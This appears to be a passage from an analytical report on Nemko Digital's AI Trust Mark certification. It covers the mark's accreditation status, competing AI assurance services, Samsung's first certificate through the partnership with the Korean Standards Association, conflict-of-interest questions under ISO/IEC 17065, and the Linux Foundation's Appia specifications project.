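According to the report on a November 2025 webinar, Nemko was then "in the process of becoming a Notified Body" for the AI Act. Neither Fernández Peñalver's June 2026 article nor the September service page mentions notified-body status or accreditation. Certifiers usually advertise such approvals, as BSI and DEKRA did, so the mark was probably still unaccredited in late 2026. Becoming a notified body would not by itself make the mark accredited, because that status covers assessments under the Act and not Nemko's own mark. The webinar report also overstated when the Act requires a notified body. It said high-risk systems would generally need one, but many providers are allowed to assess their own systems.

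### A changing product and an immature market

Even with compulsory tests and accreditation, AI would differ from kettles, which should all match the one tested in the laboratory and work the same way next year. DNV (2026) argued in March that one-time assurance is insufficient for AI because developers update models, data shift and operating conditions vary. It recommends real-time monitoring, regular updates to the evidence and new risk assessments throughout a system's life. Assessors should also examine the whole system, including the people who use it, since some dangers do not show up in the AI component alone.

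DNV was writing about safety-critical industry, and it has an interest in continuous checks because it sells AI assurance. But its point about change applies equally to a consumer product that receives software updates. Nemko's scheme partly addresses this objection, since assessors return every year and the criterion on post-market monitoring requires clients to keep watching their own systems. Between visits, though, a developer could replace its model several times, and the April 2025 slides set no threshold at which a change would require a new assessment.

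The UK roadmap counted more than 524 companies in British AI assurance, worth about £1 billion a year to the economy, and judged the quality of their services unclear. It cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. It also reported that assurance firms had trouble finding staff who understood AI, law and standards together. Nemko pairs AI specialists with experienced certifiers, which is a sensible response to that shortage.

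Access to information is a harder problem for Nemko. Companies are often reluctant to show outsiders their models or training data because they fear exposing commercial secrets. The roadmap describes a range of access, from a system's inner workings to relevant documents. A document review requires little from the client, so it is easier to sell, but the assessor depends more on what the client chooses to write down.

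The department decided to start with professional certification or registration for people who do assurance, because it thought the market was too immature for the other routes. It promised a consortium to develop the profession, and BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* reports that it now exists. The plan did not include certifying AI products. Better-qualified assessors might improve marks like Nemko's, but the plan gives buyers no direct way to compare marks.

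Nemko's competitors are also extending their certification work to AI, and some emphasise testing more. In June 2025, Intertek launched an AI assurance programme that includes independent checks of performance, bias detection and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail (Intertek, 2025). BSI already had a service for examining algorithms and datasets when the UK roadmap appeared that September. BSI says its AI Performance service checks a manufacturer's claims about performance, bias and robustness against metrics from international standards. In October 2026, it launched further schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026).

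These companies' own descriptions show that independent testing of AI was already on sale while Nemko was leaving it out of the mark, but they do not show how good the tests are. Intertek, like Nemko, appeals to a long record in product safety, claiming more than 130 years of it.

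## The Korean partnership, the Samsung certificate and the Appia Foundation

Nemko Digital built the AI Trust Mark around European law but found its first customer in South Korea. In her 2025 slides, Fernández traces the mark to Korean demand for trust in AI and to large electronics companies that wanted such a mark. Nemko Digital then formed a partnership in Korea, launched the mark, and later moved into the EU market. Korean manufacturers sell a great deal in Europe and have to meet its rules, so a mark modelled on the AI Act is useful to them.

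### From memorandum to certificate

Nemko's partner is the Korean Standards Association (KSA), which runs AI+, a Korean certification for AI products. The two signed a memorandum of understanding in November 2024, five months after Nemko Digital was founded. According to Nemko Digital's *KSA & Nemko Bringing AI Trust to Korea's Fast-Growing AI Ambitions* (2025), they agreed to respond jointly to new AI regulation, develop testing and certification methods together and explore new business models. In March 2025 they presented the mark to Korean business leaders at a joint seminar in Seoul. They signed a strategic agreement there in June, with Øyberg and KSA's chairman, Dong-min Moon, present.

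In the June agreement, the partners planned to bring the mark to market by certifying leading Korean manufacturers first, then medium-sized companies, and later looking for customers abroad. They also intended from the start to sell advice alongside certificates. Their June plans included "practical advisory and testing services", and Nemko added "regulatory response consulting" in August.

Nemko Digital wrote that the March seminar had confirmed that the market was waiting for a practical, independent certification. The first certificate nevertheless came nearly nine months after the June agreement. The company estimates that an assessment takes four to twelve weeks, so Samsung may have applied late, or its assessment may have taken longer than usual. Nemko Digital does not say when the assessment began.

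Samsung announced the certificate in mid-March 2026, and Nemko and KSA held a ceremony in Seoul on 18 March. Nemko Digital's *Samsung Earns Korea's First AI Trust Mark Certification* (2026) credits much of the preparation to Nemko Korea. Its staff worked out how Nemko's procedures and KSA's would fit together, and organised workshops and technical exchanges between the two organisations.

### What Samsung's service does

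The certificate covers a service that monitors home appliances remotely and helps diagnose faults. Its English names include Remote Diagnosis for Home Appliances and HRM Remote Support Service. Samsung offers it in about 120 countries.

Asia Business Daily describes three of its functions. One looks for early signs of a refrigerant leak in data from the compressor and temperature sensors of a fridge or air conditioner. Another uses changes in a fridge's internal temperature and cooling pattern to infer that the door is open too slightly for the door sensor to detect. The third predicts when oil or dust on an air conditioner's heat exchanger will reduce its performance. A human adviser uses the results to tell the customer what to do.

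Nemko Digital's case study describes a more powerful service, in which authorised technicians can troubleshoot an appliance remotely and adjust its software, and the system looks for abnormal patterns of use. A wrong prediction about dust would do the owner little harm, but an intruder who gained a technician's access could interfere with appliances in many homes. Usage data can also show when people are at home. Security, privacy and human control therefore deserve at least as much attention as the accuracy of the predictions.

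### What the assessors did

Nemko Digital began by assessing the system's risk level, considering its purpose, its AI methods, how independently it acts, its implications for safety and the sensitivity of its data. The case study does not give the level, so a buyer cannot tell which requirements Samsung had to meet. R1 or R2 seems likely, because predicting leaks and dirty heat exchangers probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk uses.

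KSA then interviewed Samsung's staff on site and reviewed the company's documents. Nemko Digital claims that the mark goes beyond paperwork because it validates how a company applies its processes to a particular product and how the system works in actual use. On-site interviews can support the claim about processes, but they are weaker evidence of how the system works. Nemko Digital mentions no test of whether, for example, the software catches most leaks or raises many false alarms.

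Samsung's service received KSA's own certification, AI+, at the same time as the AI Trust Mark, with high ratings for model performance, software quality and reliability, according to Digital Today. Nemko Digital's notice of the ceremony does not distinguish between the two awards and states that "this certification" confirms that the system meets international standards in performance, reliability, transparency and governance. The AI Trust Mark did not include direct testing of models at the time, so the claim about performance presumably rests on AI+.

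It is hard to tell what Samsung had to change, because Nemko Digital names no missing control, rejected document or change to the software. Three of the four challenges in the case study were external: unfinished standards, unfamiliar trust marks and shifting regulation. The fourth was to turn existing technical practices into documents and evidence that an assessor could check, which required engineering, security, governance and operations staff to agree on what the criteria meant. This suggests that Samsung already did much of what the mark requires but had not recorded it in a suitable form.

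A case study written to attract customers is unlikely to list a client's weaknesses, and Samsung may have insisted on confidentiality. But if the assessors found a serious problem and Samsung fixed it, an account of that would be the best available evidence that the process improves products. The case study supports only the smaller claim that Samsung gained better records and a governance framework it can reuse for other products.

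The Korean reports confirm the service's main functions, its reach and the award of both certificates. Both outlets appear to have relied on Samsung's announcement, so their reports are not an independent check on the assessment.

### The first holder and the case for a second

Fernández Peñalver writes that Samsung was the first organisation in the world to obtain the mark. The Korean reports describe it only as the first in South Korea, but her version is credible because Nemko knows whom it has certified. The award was the first AI Trust Mark and the first joint certification by Nemko and KSA. The headline of Nemko's *The first certification of AI granted* (2026) overstates this, because KSA was already certifying AI products. Samsung alone held 17 AI+ certificates for its appliances by March 2026.

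By June 2026, according to Fernández Peñalver, additional organisations had "begun following the same path", and companies in Taiwan, China and Europe were exploring independent assurance. She names none of them, and they may not hold certificates. In September, Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark, Testing & Independent Assurance* still used Samsung as its example. Readers can check Nemko's public certificate directory for a second holder and to see whether Samsung's certificate is current.

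Samsung clearly found the mark worth having. It cites the certificate in footnotes on at least two of its product pages, *Enabling Better Living* and *Bespoke AI*. This is better evidence than the praise in the case study, because Samsung chose to show Nemko's name to its own customers. Fernández Peñalver's explanation is plausible: exporters want a certificate that people recognise outside Korea, which AI+ may not provide. However, with 17 AI+ certificates, Samsung is unusually keen on certification, so its decision is a poor guide to what a smaller manufacturer would pay for.

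The footnote could also mislead shoppers. It describes the criteria as based on the "technical transparency and safety requirements" of the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. Someone choosing a fridge might conclude that Nemko had tested its safety or that an authority had approved it under the Act, but the certificate does not show either. The case study contains no figures on accidents, security incidents or wrong diagnoses before and after the assessment, so it cannot show that the service became safer. It quotes one executive each from Nemko Digital and Samsung, but no regulator.

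Nemko Digital also suggests that a well-publicised trust mark can raise sales by 10 to 15 per cent. It attributes the figure to experience with unnamed "comparable certification schemes" rather than to the Samsung project.

### Advising a client and certifying its product

Nemko Digital says that it supported Samsung throughout the certification and that it carried out an independent assessment with KSA, two roles that are difficult to reconcile. According to one sentence in the case study, the partners conducted the assessment and helped to "guide the system through the certification process". A diagram of the process includes training, workshops and consultations as well as interviews and checklists. On the web page for the mark, Nemko Digital likewise promises that its experts will "work with you throughout the process" so that a system meets the requirements.

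ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard for product certifiers, addresses this problem by barring a certifier from providing consultancy to its clients. The ban also covers the rest of the same legal entity and companies under the certifier's control. Consultancy here means taking part in work such as designing, making or maintaining the product, or designing and running the process or service. The certifier may still explain its requirements and findings. If Samsung's risk assessment had left out the danger of an intruder using a technician's account, an assessor could have pointed out the omission but could not have written the missing part for Samsung.

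The standard is less strict about related companies that the certifier does not control, such as a sister company with the same owner. These may advise the certifier's clients, but their staff must stay out of the certifier's management, reviews and decisions. The certifier's managers and decision-makers must also stay out of the related company's work. No one who evaluated a product may review it or decide on its certificate.

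It therefore matters which Nemko company certified Samsung, and Nemko's slides and the case study differ on this. If a separate certification company made the decision, advice from Nemko Digital might be acceptable with a proper division of staff. If Nemko Digital made the decision, it could not also have acted as Samsung's consultant under the standard.

An accreditation body would probably ask about managers too. Maralani has been responsible for both the group's certification services and Nemko Digital. That may have changed, since the case study lists Overtoom, previously the business development director, as managing director.

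However, ISO/IEC 17065 binds a certifier only if it seeks or holds accreditation under the standard, or if a contract, a scheme's rules or legislation requires it to comply. The AI Trust Mark was unaccredited in 2025 and probably still was when Samsung received it, so accreditation probably did not oblige Nemko to follow the standard. Nemko could follow it voluntarily, but no accreditation body would check. Nemko Digital's account also does not show that its staff did anything the standard forbids. "Guidance" may have meant only explaining the criteria and asking for missing documents.

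In reply, Nemko can point to its third-party status, its appeals procedure and the independent reviewer. Also, if Nemko Digital did most of the guiding in the Samsung case and KSA did the interviews and document reviews, Nemko's staff were not simply checking their own advice.

These safeguards are reasonable but incomplete. An appeals procedure mainly protects applicants that Nemko turns down, and does little for a buyer who suspects the mark was too easy to get. The case study does not mention the independent reviewer. KSA is independent of Nemko, but it had agreed to help sell the mark and needed a successful first case as much as Nemko did. Nemko could address most of the concern by publishing who advised Samsung, who evaluated the service and who made the decision.

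### The Appia Foundation

Buyers also have trouble judging the mark because Nemko gives its detailed criteria only to applicants. The Appia Foundation, which will write shared specifications for assessing AI, may eventually provide public criteria. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit best known for supporting open-source software, announced the project on 17 June 2026. Nemko is one of the project's 13 founding members. The others are Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip designer Arm; the industrial companies Siemens, Schneider Electric, Mitsubishi Electric and Omron; and Mastercard, Ericsson, Naaia and Armilla AI.

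Laws and standards often state duties in general terms. The AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but an assessor has to decide what counts as enough. Appia plans specifications in two layers, one for what a system must satisfy and one for how to evaluate it. The specifications should also define which part of a system is under examination and which company is responsible for it. With such criteria, two certifiers should reach similar conclusions about the same product, and a buyer could look up what they had checked.

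Appia also wants companies to reuse one another's evidence, which it calls evidence pass-through. Each company remains accountable for what it controls. If the maker of the recruitment software built it on another company's language model, the model's developer would show that the model meets the specifications for models and pass on the evidence. The software maker would not repeat that work, but would have to show that its ranking of applicants meets the criteria. An employer using the software would be responsible for its part, such as making sure that recruiters can overrule the ranking.

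This could save much duplicated work, especially for small companies that cannot inspect a large developer's model. It also makes everyone further along the chain depend on the first assessment. A model that does well in general tests may still treat job applicants unfairly, and an update may make earlier evidence outdated. The specifications will need to define when evidence stops being valid.

A system that meets the specifications does not automatically comply with the law. Nemko Digital (2026) calls conformity "a technical result, not a legal status", and the Appia Foundation uses the same words in its FAQ. The Foundation is a private body and claims no regulatory authority. Whether meeting its criteria satisfies a legal duty depends on the law and the country. A regulator could accept the evidence but is not obliged to.

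The members have different reasons for taking part. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents Appia as part of a missing "trust layer" in which third parties check conformity. Armilla AI insures AI systems, and its chief executive told the Linux Foundation that credible shared criteria make such systems easier to insure. Dawson (2026) writes in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* that Armilla will contribute its experience of evaluation and underwriting.

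Membership lets Nemko Digital help write criteria that its competitors may later have to use. The Foundation lists only Nemko and Naaia in the group that tests, assesses and certifies AI, and larger certifiers such as BSI, DNV and Intertek are not among the founders. But the specifications will need support from those competitors to become a common standard, and customers gain little from shared criteria that only a few certifiers accept.

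Appia has its own conflict of interest. Its members write the specifications, and they include companies whose models and products would be assessed and companies that would sell the assessments. The Foundation plans to set up an advisory board of people from universities, government and civil society. It also promises to publish the specifications, so outsiders could see whether the criteria are too lenient. Some specifications will refer to standards that other bodies publish on their own terms, so applying these specifications in full may require access to those standards.

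Appia's specifications are meant to supply criteria from which others can build certification schemes. It is not yet clear whether the Foundation will also run its own schemes, a decision it has left to its steering committee. If it leaves schemes to others, Nemko could rebuild the AI Trust Mark on Appia's criteria. A scheme owned by Appia might compete with the mark.

At the launch, Nemko Digital published a roadmap with a full white paper and detailed specifications planned for August 2026, a webinar and newsletter for September, and a conference or roundtable for the autumn. A white paper was already available at the launch, and new members joined soon afterwards, including the confidential AI company OPAQUE (2026), which announced its membership in July. The Appia Foundation writes in its FAQ that members are still drafting the specifications, but the FAQ is undated. On its September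 service page, Nemko Digital named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as foundations of its testing, but not Appia.
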